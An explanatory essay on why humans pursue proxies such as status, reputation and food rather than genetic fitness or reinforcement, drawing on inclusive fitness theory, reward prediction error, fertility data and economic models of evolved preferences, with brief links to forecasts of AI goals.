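# Why people pursue neither genetic fitness nor reinforcement for its own sake, and how human values could arise from proxies

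## The puzzle, and what fitness and reinforcement are

Two processes shape what human beings want. Over thousands of generations, natural selection spread the genes of ancestors who left many descendants or helped their relatives to do so. Over a single life, learning strengthens the thoughts and actions that the brain's reward system registers as having turned out well. The standard of success is the spread of genes for selection and reward for learning, but few people aim at either. They want to earn their colleagues' respect, finish a book or be honest with a friend, and some forgo children or comfort to do so. Evolutionary biologists and psychologists have argued for decades about how this happens. Artificial intelligence researchers took up the question later, because they train systems by a standard of success and want to know what those systems will pursue.

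Daniel Kokotajlo (2025) describes the puzzle in *AI Goals Forecast*, where he lists goals that an advanced AI system might acquire and uses people as a comparison. He writes that evolution selected the human genome for inclusive genetic fitness, and that within a lifetime, dopamine and other processes strengthen some connections between neurons and weaken others. Yet most people do not seem to care mainly about their fitness or about getting reinforced. Wanting children and grandchildren is fairly close to wanting genetic fitness, and a heroin addict or an egoist bent on personal happiness is fairly close to wanting reinforcement, but most people's values are much more varied.

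Kokotajlo suggested that other concepts presumably become goals, such as reputation among one's peers, career achievements, making the world a better place, and honesty. He thought people come to pursue these for their own sake because the concepts are salient, meaning that a learner readily notices and represents them, and because pursuing them successfully goes along with reinforcement, genetic fitness, or both. Such a concept is commonly called a proxy, which is something that went along with fitness or reward in past conditions but is distinct from both. Kokotajlo thought AI systems might acquire proxies too, and gave even odds that these would figure prominently in the goals of the system he was forecasting.

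The "or" in that explanation joins two different stories. A woman may care about her reputation because ancestors who cared about theirs left more descendants, so she was born liking approval. Or she may care because good standing brought her company, help and treats as a child, and she learned to value it. The stories can also combine, if she was born liking approval and learned what a reputation is. Telling them apart requires knowing fairly precisely what fitness and reinforcement are.

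### Inclusive genetic fitness

In the simplest sense, an organism's fitness is the number of offspring it leaves. In the 1960s, the biologist William Hamilton widened this to include relatives, who are likely to carry copies of the same genes. Birch (2017), in *The inclusive fitness controversy*, describes Hamilton's quantity as a weighted sum of all the effects an individual's behaviour has on its own reproduction and that of others. The weight of each effect depends on how closely the individual is related to whoever it affects. Hamilton's weights were one-half for full siblings, one-quarter for half-siblings and one-eighth for cousins.

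From this comes Hamilton's rule, a condition for natural selection to favour a costly act of help:

rB > C

Here C is the number of offspring the helper forgoes, B is the number of extra offspring the recipient has, and r is the relatedness between the two. Suppose a man's help lets his full sister have three extra children but leaves him with one fewer of his own. Then rB is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, which is greater than the C of 1, so selection favours the help. If he gives the same help to a half-sister, rB is only 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, so selection works against it.

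A rare gene in the man has a one-half chance of being in each of his own children and a one-quarter chance of being in each of his full sister's children. Three nieces therefore carry 0.75 copies on average, compared with 0.5 for the child he did not have. *Quantitative genetic versions of Hamilton's rule with empirical applications* explains that it doesn't matter whose body a gene is in, as long as the gene leaves more copies than the alternative version.

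Biologists have checked the inequality in the wild. *Helping in cooperatively breeding long-tailed tits* reports on small birds that help feed the young at other pairs' nests. Helpers survive less well, which reduces their genetic contribution by about 0.029 units. Their help raises the number of sons from the brood that join the breeding population by about 0.29, and their average relatedness to the brood is 0.16, so the weighted gain from that brood alone is about 0.047. The gain exceeds the loss, so the rule holds, though the margin is thin and most helpers are feeding birds less closely related to them than full siblings.

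Hamilton's definition also excludes help received from relatives. If the sister repays her brother years later and he raises two more children as a result, those children count toward her inclusive fitness, because her action produced them. Responding to a recent proposal to include received help, Wild and West (2026) show in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness* that crediting a helper with help both given and received counts some offspring twice and makes helping look more advantageous than it is.

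That is one of several ongoing disputes about the rule. Van Veelen (2025) writes in *The general version of Hamilton's rule* that researchers agree the classical version works when the fitness effects of behaviour are linear and independent of one another, but agree much less about other cases. Birch agrees with critics that inclusive fitness makes sense as a property of one individual only if the effects of different individuals' behaviour are additive, and thinks this is roughly true when selection is weak. The puzzle about human motives remains whichever side is right, because all of them are describing what selection favours. Wild and West write that selection makes organisms appear "as if" designed to maximise fitness, and animals such as long-tailed tits don't do the rule's calculations themselves.

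### Reinforcement, reward and prediction error

Reinforcement strengthens whatever thought or behaviour led to an outcome that the learner's own reward system registers as good. A toddler says "please", gets a biscuit, and says "please" more often from then on.

The reward signal is the toddler's internal response to the biscuit, not the biscuit itself. Without that response, the biscuit would not strengthen any behavior. In the essay *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, describes a taste bud as a molecular sensor connected to reinforcement circuitry. When sugar touches the sensor, it sets off an internal signal that makes the eater want more foods like the one just eaten.

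Rewards such as food and the reinforcement signal they trigger in the brain often don't go together. An artificial sweetener triggers much of the signal without supplying the calories. A fifth slice of cake triggers far less of it than an identical first slice. Heroin acts on the circuitry directly, without any food, friend or achievement. So "she wants the reward" can mean that she wants the cake or that she wants its effect in her brain, and only the second would count as pursuing reinforcement. Some triggers, such as sweetness, work from birth and are called primary rewards. Others, such as banknotes, work only after the learner has found out what they lead to, and psychologists call these secondary reinforcers.

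A learner that waited for the biscuit every time before adjusting anything would learn slowly. The standard theory holds that learners also keep a running estimate of how much reward is still to come from the situation they are in (the value function), and that the learning comes from surprises relative to that estimate. The size of the surprise is the reward prediction error:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

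Here δ (delta) is the error, and r is the reward just received, not the relatedness r above. V(now) is the reward the learner expected from the situation it was in, and V(next) is the reward it expects from the situation it has just entered. The factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, makes later reward count for less than immediate reward. When things go better than expected, δ is positive, and the learner raises its estimate and becomes more inclined to repeat what it did; a negative δ has the opposite effect.

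Suppose a girl hears an ice-cream van's chime for the first time and soon gets an ice cream worth 1 unit of reward. Let γ be 0.9, and let nothing else of value follow. The chime has no value to her yet, so the error when she eats is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. If she corrects her estimate by half the error each time, the chime's value rises to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875, while the error shrinks by half with each ice cream. Once the chime is worth 1, the ice cream produces no error.

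By then the surprise comes when she hears the chime. On an ordinary afternoon, when she expects nothing, hearing it produces an error of 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9. If the van then drives past without stopping, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1, and the chime loses some of its value. The chime now drives learning in its own right, though it isn't sweet itself, but this is still far from her caring about chimes for their own sake.

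The release of dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, looks a lot like δ. In the 1990s, Wolfram Schultz and colleagues recorded from dopamine neurons in monkeys and found that they fired in bursts when the monkeys received unexpected juice. After training, the burst came at the cue that predicted the juice, and firing dipped below its usual rate when the expected juice failed to arrive. On this reading, dopamine is more like a correction than like the "pleasure chemical" of popular writing. It is probably not the whole mechanism, and Kokotajlo allows for "various other processes".

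### Three questions about one behaviour

We can explain in three ways why a man eats ice cream at midnight. Natural selection favoured a sweet tooth because it helped people get calories when sugar and fat were scarce. The reward signal that sugar and fat set off strengthens his habit of visiting the freezer. And he has his own aim, which may be to enjoy the taste, cheer himself up, or keep an unhappy friend company. All three explanations can be true at once, and none of them determines the others. Symons (1990), in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, pointed out that calling a trait an adaptation is a claim about its history, so the human taste for sugar is an adaptation whether or not it benefits anyone today.

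People most easily confuse the questions when the subject is emotion. Anger exists because angry ancestors had more children. Yudkowsky, in *Evolutionary Psychology* (2007), denies that someone who has just been punched on the nose is therefore subconsciously trying to have children: "Cognitive causes are made of neurons. Evolutionary causes are made of ancestors." The psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides had drawn the same distinction in *The Past Explains the Present* (1990), using vindictiveness as their example. They describe the vindictive person's goal as injuring whoever offended them. The function of the trait is deterrence, but nothing in the person's mind need represent deterrence, even unconsciously.

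Yudkowsky argues that people don't pursue genetic fitness even unconsciously. A motive that people hide from themselves must still be somewhere in the brain. Stalin may have believed he was an altruist, but if power corrupted him, some circuit in his brain registered gains and losses of power. A hidden desire for genetic fitness would likewise need a circuit that registered something like genetic fitness. To illustrate that people lack one, Yudkowsky describes a couple who meet in a bar and have sex using a condom. Each responds to cues that were once associated with fertility or resources, and being certain that no child will result doesn't reduce their desire.

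A better objection is that a chess program only executes instructions, yet people readily say that it tries to win. Executing adaptations therefore does not, by itself, rule out maximising fitness. But a chess program also contains a score for how good a position is and picks moves by that score. Tooby and Cosmides (1992), in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, accept that some human mechanisms work in a similar way, with goals such as "stay warm" and "protect your infant", but they hold that no mechanism has maximising fitness as its represented goal. One can test this, at least in principle, by finding situations where warmth, sex or status no longer leads to descendants and seeing whether people pursue those things or descendants.

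### How the idea reached writing on AI

The phrase "adaptation-executers" came from a dispute about method. In the 1980s some researchers studied human behaviour by measuring how well it served reproduction in the present. The anthropologist Robin Dunbar, whom Tooby and Cosmides quote, suggested that varied social customs might all express one deep rule such as "Maximize the number of offspring you rear to maturity". In 1990 Symons, and then Tooby and Cosmides, argued that present reproduction explains nothing about how present minds work, because selection built those minds in the past. They concluded that humans are "adaptation-executers, not fitness-strivers". If people maximise anything, it is the cues that accompanied fitness in ancestral environments, which Tooby and Cosmides call "a profoundly different thing". They also suspected that ordinary language contributed to the confusion,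 because people naturally think in terms of purposes, and so speak of evolution's "goal" and then attribute that goal to the organism.

Richard Alexander, a biologist at the University of Michigan, took the other side in *Epigenetic Rules and Darwinian Algorithms* (1990). He insisted that one must study behaviour and its reproductive effects before saying anything about mechanisms, and he thought the human environment, being chiefly social, had changed less since the Pleistocene than his opponents assumed. But he agreed with them almost entirely about conscious motives. In his view, the goals people seek may be distant correlates of reproductive success. People may seek status or reputation, which may go with power, which may go with wealth, which may go with access to the resources of reproduction. They may not consciously seek reproductive success itself, and may vehemently deny that they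 do.

Reputation was already an example of a proxy thirty-five years before Kokotajlo used it. In Alexander's account, reputation leads to fitness. Kokotajlo's explanation adds a second route, through reinforcement within a lifetime, and offers salience as a reason why people learn some correlates as goals and not others. Most of the uncertainty is in what Kokotajlo adds. Two camps that otherwise agreed on little both accepted that people seldom aim at fitness.

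Yudkowsky took the phrase from Tooby and Cosmides and brought it to a much wider readership in his essays of November 2007. In *Thou Art Godshatter*, published two days after the essay on adaptation-executers, he described how evolution's single criterion gave rise to many human values: "One pure utility function splintered into a thousand shards of desire." The essay is about people, but writers on AI alignment, the effort to give AI systems the goals their makers intend, came to treat human evolution as a precedent, because it selected hard for one thing and produced minds that wanted others.

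A later post, *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, separates two claims that readers of this tradition often accept together. The first, which the post calls "hopefully uncontroversial", is that people do not literally optimise for genetic fitness and regularly trade it off against other values. The second is that the future would not be particularly good if an AI's objectives included goodness only in the way that human values include fitness. Someone can accept the first claim, as Alexander very nearly did, and still doubt the second.

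## How far human behaviour departs from genetic fitness

### What someone who aimed at fitness would do

A man in a rich country today who wanted above all to spread his genes would apply to every sperm bank that might take him, in as many countries as the rules allowed. Twenty children from his donations would carry, on average, ten copies of a rare gene of his, compared with one copy in the two children he might raise at home. He would also urge his relatives to donate. If a full brother fathered twenty children this way, they would carry another five copies on average. A woman with the same aim would donate eggs as often as clinics let her and have as many children of her own as she could bring up safely.

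Very few people live as if they were aiming at genetic fitness. Sperm banks pay their donors, whereas men who aimed at fitness would offer to pay the banks. The banks turn away most applicants, so the small number of donors is weak evidence by itself, but most men never try to find out whether they would qualify.

Most people love their children, but it is usually hard to tell whether a parent cares about the child or the child's genes, because the two come together. *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* uses imaginary cases to separate them. If your children could move their minds onto silicon and leave their genomes behind, would you feel that almost everything of value about them had gone? Would you agree to be killed if your atoms were then used to spread your genes as effectively as possible? A person who cared only about fitness would eagerly accept the second offer. These cases test intuitions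 and are not data, but adoption separates the two in real life, and adoptive parents go to great trouble for children who are no more closely related to them than a stranger's child would be.

### The fall in fertility

Demographers measure fertility as the number of births a woman would have over her lifetime at the current birth rates for each age. Without migration, about 2.1 births per woman keep a population steady in the long run where few people die young. The United Nations' *World Fertility 2024* (2025) puts the global average for 2024 at 2.2, down from about 5 in the 1960s and 3.3 in 1990. Fertility is below 2.1 in 55% of countries and areas, which are home to more than two-thirds of the world's people. It is below 1 in China, South Korea, Singapore and Ukraine, but still 4 or more in over a tenth of countries, mostly in sub-Saharan Africa.

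Later official figures from rich countries are among the lowest on record. The European Union's fertility rate was 1.34 in 2024, the lowest since the series began in 2001, according to the Brussels Times' *EU fertility falls to historic low, exposing decades-long population challenge* (2026). Japan's rate for 2025 was 1.14, according to Xinhua's *Japan births, fertility rate hit record lows in 2025*. Alberga (2026) reports in *StatCan says fertility rate remains at the all-time low* that Canada's was 1.26.

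People in low-fertility countries still want children, but other wishes often take priority. The United Nations report notes that they tend to have fewer children than they would like, and end up childless more often than they intended.

Fertility fell as countries grew richer, and within twentieth-century industrial countries, richer people generally had fewer children. *The relationship between life-course accumulated income and childbearing* (Kolk, 2022) explains why this puzzled economists. Most people want children, and children are expensive, so economists would expect richer people to have more of them, as they do of most expensive things that people want. The economist Gary Becker attributed the pattern to the time that children take from their parents, since an hour away from work costs more to someone who earns more. As wages rise, a child becomes more expensive relative to other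 things, and people choose more of the other things.

Economists still argue about how well Becker's explanation works, partly because it assumes that parents can't pay someone else to do the childcare. But if Becker was even partly right, people were having fewer children in order to have more leisure and goods. A fitness-maximiser would value leisure and goods only as means to more descendants, and would have no reason to make that trade once it stopped helping the family line.

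### Whether success still brings descendants

Many people work harder for status than for a large family. If high status led to more descendants, their ambition might still serve fitness, whether or not they intended it to. Researchers have studied both non-industrial and industrial societies to see whether status has this effect.

von Rueden and Jaeggi (2016), in *Men's status and reproductive success in 33 nonindustrial societies*, pooled 288 results from 46 studies. The studies measured men's status by strength and size, hunting ability, wealth or political influence, and measured reproduction by such things as number of wives, number of births and number of surviving children. Across all of them, the correlation between status and reproduction was 0.19, on a scale where 0 is no relationship and 1 is a perfect one. Status therefore accounts for less than 4% of the differences between men.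 For males of other primate species, the corresponding figure was 0.80, although that compares rank with mating success alone and the human figure mixes several measures.

A correlation of 0.19 is weak, but a weak advantage can matter a lot if it persists over hundreds of generations. The advantage of status also seems not to depend on farming. Von Rueden and Jaeggi found a correlation of 0.18 both for farmers with ploughs and for foragers, even though many foraging societies are fairly egalitarian. Present-day foragers are an imperfect stand-in for people of the Pleistocene, and the analysis covers only men, but it supports the idea that status was associated with fitness for a long time.

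The review *Socio-economic status is a social construct with heritable components and genetic consequences* describes about 15,000 men's wills from England, dating from the sixteenth to the twentieth century, in which the wealthiest men left nearly twice as many offspring as the poorest. After the Industrial Revolution, people with higher incomes came to have fewer children than people with lower incomes in much of the world.

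Vining (1986), in *Social versus reproductive success*, called that reversal the central theoretical problem of human sociobiology, the field that explained social behaviour by its effects on reproduction. Vining reviewed the evidence from modern urbanised societies and found that people with more wealth, success and measured ability had fewer children. The exception was people who had their children between 1935 and 1960, when fertility was rising, and these were the cohorts sociobiologists had most often cited in support of their view.

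*Cultural and reproductive success in industrial societies* (Pérusse, 1993) found no correlation between status and number of children in a representative sample of French-Canadian men. But status accounted for as much as 62% of the variation in the men's potential fertility, which Pérusse estimated from how often they had sex. High-status men were still behaving in ways that would once have brought them more children, and Pérusse concluded that status would still lead to substantially more children without contraception and monogamy. The estimate of potential fertility is hypothetical, since nobody knows how these men and their partners would have behaved without contraception.

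More recent work has complicated Vining's picture. Kolk used Swedish tax and birth registers to compare total income over adult life with number of children for everyone born between 1940 and 1970 who stayed in the country and survived to the end of the study. Men with higher lifetime incomes had more children in every cohort. Those in the lowest income categories averaged fewer than 1.5 children, and those in the higher categories well over 2. Among women born in 1940, higher income went with slightly fewer children, but by the 1960 cohort it generally went with more.

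Italy now shows a similar pattern. Gil-Hernández, Vignoli and colleagues (2026), in *Positive effects of his and her income on first births*, analysed Tuscan tax records from 2003 to 2022, covering about eight million person-years. Higher income made a first birth more likely for both men and women, and among married couples, those with two high earners were the most likely to become parents. The relationship grew slightly stronger in the late 2010s. But in a cohort of Chilean women past childbearing age, *Fertility Dynamics and Life History Tactics Vary by Socioeconomic Position* found that those of higher social position had fewer children.

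So success doesn't always mean fewer descendants in modern societies. The relationship has changed direction with time and place, and anyone who bases the case against fitness-maximising on Vining's finding alone has to explain the Swedish data. But the Swedish figures aren't evidence that rich people aim at fitness. In the later cohorts, even the men with the highest incomes averaged only about 2.5 children, when they could have afforded many more. Most of the difference arises because people with no children or one tend to have low incomes, while those with two to four tend to have high incomes. Money seems to go with starting a family of ordinary size rather than a very large one, and parenthood may affect earnings as well as the other way round.

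### Sweet food, status and evolutionary mismatch

A trait that helped ancestors can harm their descendants if the environment changes faster than the genes do. Biologists call this evolutionary mismatch, and the usual example is the taste for sweet and fatty food.

When honey, ripe fruit and fatty meat were scarce, people who ate as much as they could whenever they found some were more likely to survive a lean month. Where food is always plentiful, the extra energy doesn't help anyone survive or have children, and too much of it causes obesity and diabetes. People still like these foods because genes change over many generations, and supermarkets have existed for only a few.

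Overeating does much of its harm after people have had their children, so it probably doesn't reduce their number of descendants much. Mismatch in sex and status affects fitness more. In the past, status helped men find partners, which led to sex and then children. Pérusse's results suggest that status still helps men find partners and have sex, but that this no longer leads to more children.

Contraception can't be the whole explanation, however, because it makes small families easier to achieve but doesn't explain why people want them. Births fell across much of Europe before modern contraceptives existed. People who wanted smaller families used older methods, such as withdrawal and abstinence, and Kolk notes that high-status groups were the first to have fewer children.

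*Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness* (Goodman, Koupil and Lawson, 2012) sets out and tests the anthropologist Hillard Kaplan's explanation for why people in modern economies have few children. Kaplan proposed that selection gave people a drive for wealth and status and a tendency to balance the number of their children against these, because wealth and status used to be good predictors of whether children would survive and reproduce. In a modern economy nearly all children survive, but there is almost no limit to what parents can spend on a child's education and prospects. Parents who still make the same trade-off will therefore have few children and invest heavily in each. On this account, wanting one's children to do well in life is itself a proxy that no longer reliably increases fitness.

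### Whether having fewer children pays in the long run

Alternatively, small families might be good for genetic fitness, which would explain much of the puzzle. Parents who have two children instead of four might eventually have more descendants if those two are richer, healthier and better able to raise families. The low birth rate would then be misleading because it counts only one generation.

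Parents who have two children instead of four will have as many grandchildren only if each of the two has twice as many children as each of the four would have had. Something like this may have happened to a degree in harsher times. *When fecundity does not equal fitness* followed three generations of Finns in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, when many children died and few couples limited births, and found evidence of a trade-off between how many children a woman had and how well those children did. Several mathematical models showed that the same could be true of rich modern societies. But as *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I* points out, much of the early work on this question was theoretical and didn't examine what people did.

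Goodman and colleagues could test it because Sweden keeps unusually good records. They started with 13,672 people born at Uppsala's university hospital between 1915 and 1929, found out how many children those people's parents had and how well off the household was, and traced the descendants to 2009. That gave them four generations, counting the parents.

Growing up in a small family did help children socially. Compared with children from families with seven or more children, those from families with one or two got school marks about a third of a standard deviation higher, were much more likely to go to university, and had higher incomes as adults. The benefit was greatest in families that were already well off. Much of it lasted into the next two generations, though it grew weaker.

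Having a small family didn't lead to more descendants. The grandchildren and great-grandchildren of parents with small families were no more likely to survive to adulthood or marry, and they didn't have more children. Goodman and colleagues also found no ideal family size among the people born in Uppsala, beyond which another child would reduce the eventual number of descendants. The number of grandchildren rose almost linearly with the number of children, up to the largest families. These people had 1.7 children on average, far fewer than would have maximised their fitness.

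The researchers then estimated each person's long-term genetic contribution by adding up the children that all living descendants could still expect to have, weighted by relatedness. This estimate had a correlation of 0.84 with the person's own number of children. Part of the correlation is automatic, since people without children can't have grandchildren. But the relationship did not bend downwards among the largest families, as it should have if children from those families had gone on to leave fewer descendants.

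The results come from one part of one country, whose generous welfare state may have protected children in large families. Someone who thinks small families maximise long-run fitness could also appeal to rare disasters that only well-connected families survive, which can't be tested with data from twentieth-century Sweden. On present evidence, though, Kaplan's explanation looks much better. Even if small families had increased fitness, that would have shown only that parents' behaviour served fitness, not that fitness was their aim. Parents who pay for a tutor usually want their child to have a good life, and few are thinking about great-grandchildren.

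Some people plan their lives around having many descendants, so it is false that nobody cares about anything like fitness. Even these people may not aim purely at fitness, though. In the Chilean cohort, women of lower social position had more children. If poverty caused that, a parent who aimed purely at fitness should at least consider keeping their children poor to have more grandchildren. Most parents, including those who want eight children, would find the idea revolting.

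### Whether natural selection succeeded after all

The human population grew from about 2.5 billion in 1950, according to StatisticsTimes' *Demographics of World*, to 8.2 billion in 2024, according to Scoop's *UN Projects World Population To Peak Within This Century* (2024). No other large wild animal has had comparable population growth. One could say that if natural selection was "for" making copies of human genes, it succeeded spectacularly, whatever people intended.

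Much of the recent growth came from people living longer. Life expectancy rose from about 46 years in 1950 to about 74 in 2026. There are around 132 million births a year, which according to the United Nations report is the same as in the early 1980s, when there were far fewer people. The desires behind the growth were mostly ordinary, such as wanting to eat, avoid pain and keep one's children alive. Those desires still work well as proxies for genetic fitness. The argument is a fair reply to anyone who describes human motives as a biological disaster.

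But population size is different from fitness in the sense that matters to selection, which acts on differences in how well versions of a gene spread. If every version doubles its number of copies, none has gained on the others. A childless man doesn't raise his inclusive fitness by belonging to a growing species, though he can raise it by helping his relatives have more children.

The answer also depends on when one counts the population. The United Nations expects it to peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (Aris, 2026) describes a paper by the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick that puts the peak in 2056. They think world fertility has probably already dropped below the replacement level, though *Humanity likely dips below replacement fertility for the first time* reports their caution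 that the gap, a few hundredths of a child, is within the margin of error.

A reader commenting on *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* extended the population argument to space. If people settled the galaxy, their intelligence would have let them spread their genes more than any other animal. The commenter doubted that this would happen. Even if it did, the settlers might have gone for adventure, money or religious freedom, as earlier settlers did. The population argument is about outcomes, so it doesn't explain why people who had so many descendants were mostly trying to do something else.

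Another reply is that selection hasn't finished adapting people to modern conditions, which are very new. People differ in how much they want children. If some of that difference is genetic, those who want large families will leave more descendants, and the desire will spread. The Uppsala records show a faint sign of this. People from families of seven or more had an estimated long-term fitness about 0.12 standard deviations higher than people from families of one or two. Goodman and colleagues had no genetic data, so upbringing could explain the difference just as well. Even if the desire does spread, most people don't want so many children now, and wanting children is still different from wanting copies of one's genes.

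The most philosophical objection is that humans can't have failed at evolution's goal, because evolution has no goals. "Fitness" is a way of describing the fact that some genes left more copies than others. Even if there had been a goal, it would be unclear whether it was to have many descendants or many copies of one's genome, since the two went together throughout the past and differ only in imaginary cases like the children on silicon. *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* accepts all of this, saying that evolution "is not really the sort of entity that can want".

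The objection is correct, and it's a good reason to avoid saying that humans "failed" or "disobeyed" evolution. But even though evolution has no target, we still need to explain why selection produced minds that want food, sex, status and thriving children, but have no overriding wish for descendants. For a very long time, genes spread according to how many descendants their carriers had or helped relatives to have, yet the people who resulted use contraception, save for their children's education and seldom think about sperm banks.

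## Why natural selection rewards means rather than descendants

Genes spread when their carriers leave more descendants. Economists usually take people's desires as given, but a few have asked why selection didn't produce people who want descendants and work out the rest. A woman like this would eat only to stay alive and have children. The economists answer that wanting descendants helps only as much as one's beliefs about how to get them are right.

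### How a liking corrects a mistake

Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, model this with an agent that has one chance to accept or reject an option, such as eating some food. The agent succeeds if it survives long enough to reproduce, and otherwise fails. Its chance of success is p if it accepts and q if it rejects, so selection favours accepting whenever p is greater than q. But the agent doesn't know p or q. It must estimate them from rough signs, such as whether game is plentiful or whether a jealous rival is guarding the food.

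The agent wants success, which counts for 1 in its decisions. It may also have an inborn liking for the act of accepting, of size y. Let δ be its estimate of how much accepting would add to its chance of success. (This δ is different from the reward prediction error, which goes by the same letter.) The agent accepts when

y + δ > 0

If y is zero, the agent eats only when it believes eating will help it reproduce. If y is positive, it also sometimes eats when it believes eating will do slight harm. If y is negative, the agent has a distaste for eating.

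Suppose, with invented numbers, that eating a piece of fatty meat would add 0.03 to a woman's chance of reproducing. She doesn't know what fat does for a pregnancy and estimates the effect at −0.02, so on that estimate alone she would turn the meat down. A liking for fat worth 0.05 corrects her mistake by bringing the total to 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.03, so she eats. The next day she finds meat near a leopard's den. Eating it would lower her chance by 0.03, and she estimates this correctly. But the same liking brings the total to 0.05 − 0.03 = 0.02, so she eats and is worse off.

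If she came across the two meals equally often, a liking of 0.05 would gain her nothing overall. A liking of 0.025 would do better, because she would then eat the first meal and skip the second. Selection can produce such a value without anyone understanding nutrition, because women whose liking is closer to it have slightly more children.

Samuelson and Swinkels prove a general rule for the best y. They assume that options the agent rates more highly are, on average, at least as good as those it rates lower. Writing Δ for the true difference p − q, the best liking satisfies

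E[Δ | δ = −y] = 0

The left-hand side is the average true benefit of accepting when the agent is exactly undecided. If that average were positive, a slightly stronger liking would improve the agent's choices, and if it were negative, a slightly weaker one would.

Therefore, y = 0 is best only when the agent is correct at the margin, meaning that options it believes make no difference do make none on average. An agent that processes its information without error always meets this condition. It may still choose badly when its information is poor, but no liking could help. An agent that makes errors meets the condition only if they happen to cancel at exactly that point. Samuelson and Swinkels show that this would be a coincidence, and that it would have to recur in every kind of situation the agent faced.

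One of their examples shows how much a liking can help. The chance of success from accepting is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the agent sees it exactly. Rejecting always gives a one-third chance, but the agent's estimate of it is random, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The best liking for accepting is worth as much to the agent as an extra one-third chance of success. Without the liking, the agent succeeds 50% of the time, the same as if it always accepted. With it, the agent succeeds about 52.5% of the time. Perfect knowledge would raise this to about 55.6%, so the liking makes up for almost half of what the agent loses through ignorance.

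### Why likings don't match the value of what people like

In this model, likings make up for what the agent fails to understand, so people don't necessarily like things in proportion to how much those things helped their ancestors reproduce. If people like sex and know that courtship leads to it, selection doesn't have to make courtship pleasant, however much it contributes to reproduction.

A liking changes only decisions that were already close, so whether it helps depends on the mistakes people make in those decisions rather than on the average size of their mistakes. Samuelson and Swinkels describe an agent who overestimates an option on average but still does better with an added liking for it, because the agent underestimates the option whenever the decision is close. Where people's judgement is nearly worthless, the urge should be strong enough to override it. For example, people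 can stop themselves blinking for only a few seconds, and they rarely have good evidence that not blinking is wise.

The same reasoning can explain temptation. A hunter may be a good judge of whether today's hunt is dangerous but a poor judge of whether he can afford to skip a meal, since a famine can follow many good years. If he liked steak very much, he would hunt recklessly, but if he liked it only a little, he would pass up steaks he ought to eat. He does better if he likes steak moderately and also feels some discomfort at leaving a steak in front of him uneaten. Samuelson and Swinkels think this is why people can ignore cashews in a cupboard but struggle to ignore a bowl of them within reach. They call an option "salient" if its presence stimulates the senses reliably enough for selection to attach a feeling to it. Kokotajlo uses the word more broadly, for concepts that a learner readily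 notices.

The model assumes that the agent uses a single rule to turn all its evidence into estimates, so selection cannot improve people's beliefs instead of changing what they want. This simplification is reasonable because a mutation can easily make someone like carrots a little more, but it is much harder for mutations to produce a brain that is born knowing what vitamin A is and how it affects the body. A woman who wanted only descendants would also need to know, for instance, that a random sexual encounter has about a 2% chance of leading to a successful birth, and how this chance varies with age and health.

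### Too few births to learn from

People who aren't born knowing which foods and partners lead to children would have trouble learning it from experience. Robson (2001) explains in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior* that each person has only a few children, and luck affects how many, so anyone who judged diets by the number of children that followed would often choose the wrong diet. An inborn taste for the right food avoids this problem because it reflects what happened to a very large number of ancestors.

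Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, give a worked example. Option A produces two offspring with probability 2/3 and one with probability 1/3. Option B reverses these probabilities. A is better, with an average of 5/3 offspring compared with 4/3 for B. An individual who doesn't know this tries each option once and then commits to whichever produced more, tossing a coin if they tie. A produces more in the trial with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, and the options tie with probability 4/9. The individual therefore ends up with A two-thirds of the time and B one-third.

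Leaving aside the trials themselves, experimenters average about 1.56 offspring, while individuals born preferring A average about 1.67. If the two groups started out equal in size, the second would be about twice as large as the first after ten generations.

Births also come too late for people to learn much from them. Samuelson and Swinkels point out that learning by trial and error how particular nutrients affect healthy births would take too long to be useful. A woman who lost her first baby could blame the food, an illness, the father or bad luck, and would need years to test even one of these explanations.

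People cannot learn from their own experience to avoid a danger that gives no warning before it kills them. Samuelson and Swinkels imagine a swamp full of snakes whose bite is always fatal. A traveller has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being bitten on each crossing, and otherwise notices nothing. They also imagine a poisonous mushroom that kills 2 in 1,000 of those who eat it and makes the rest sick. Eating the mushroom once is more dangerous than crossing the swamp once, but most people who eat it find out that it is poisonous and stop. Someone who survives the swamp learns nothing, and has about a 63% chance of dying over a thousand crossings. An inborn fear of snakes is therefore more useful than an inborn fear of mushrooms, and many people fear snakes even when they know that a particular snake is harmless.

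Individuals still have much to learn for themselves. Robson and Robalino describe a forager choosing both what to look for and where. The benefits of a varied diet stay much the same for many generations, so selection can build in a taste for variety. But the location of the berries changes too fast for selection to track, so the forager has to learn it. In *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, Robson (2001) analyses a similar problem, in which individuals repeatedly choose between gambles whose odds they don't know. A utility function scores outcomes by how much an individual wants them. Individuals whose utility function reflects how fast each outcome produces offspring can adapt quickly by following a simple rule of thumb, without any beliefs about probabilities. Conversely, any rule for choosing that works best whatever the odds must imply this utility function.

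Robson compares this with Deep Blue, the chess program that beat the world champion in 1997. It could not calculate most games to the end, so it scored positions partly by the pieces left on the board. One could work out how much each piece should count by analysing many complete games. Similarly, a taste for food can work as a score that reflects the results of many complete lives.

In *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, the philosopher Jack Vromen (2003) questions Robson's account of where flexible choice came from. He argues that Robson overlooks several distinctions made in other evolutionary work, and that taking them seriously leads to a somewhat different picture of human behaviour. But the small-sample argument needs only the premise that a few births are poor evidence, which is hard to dispute.

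### Combining ancestral and local information

Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, ask what desires would make the best use of both kinds of information. They treat natural selection, a long process of trial and error, as if it were an employer choosing an employee's desires. The employer has information s about things that stayed constant over many generations, such as fatty food being a good source of energy. The employee has information t about local conditions, such as where the prey is today. The employer can shape what the employee wants but can't tell the employee s.

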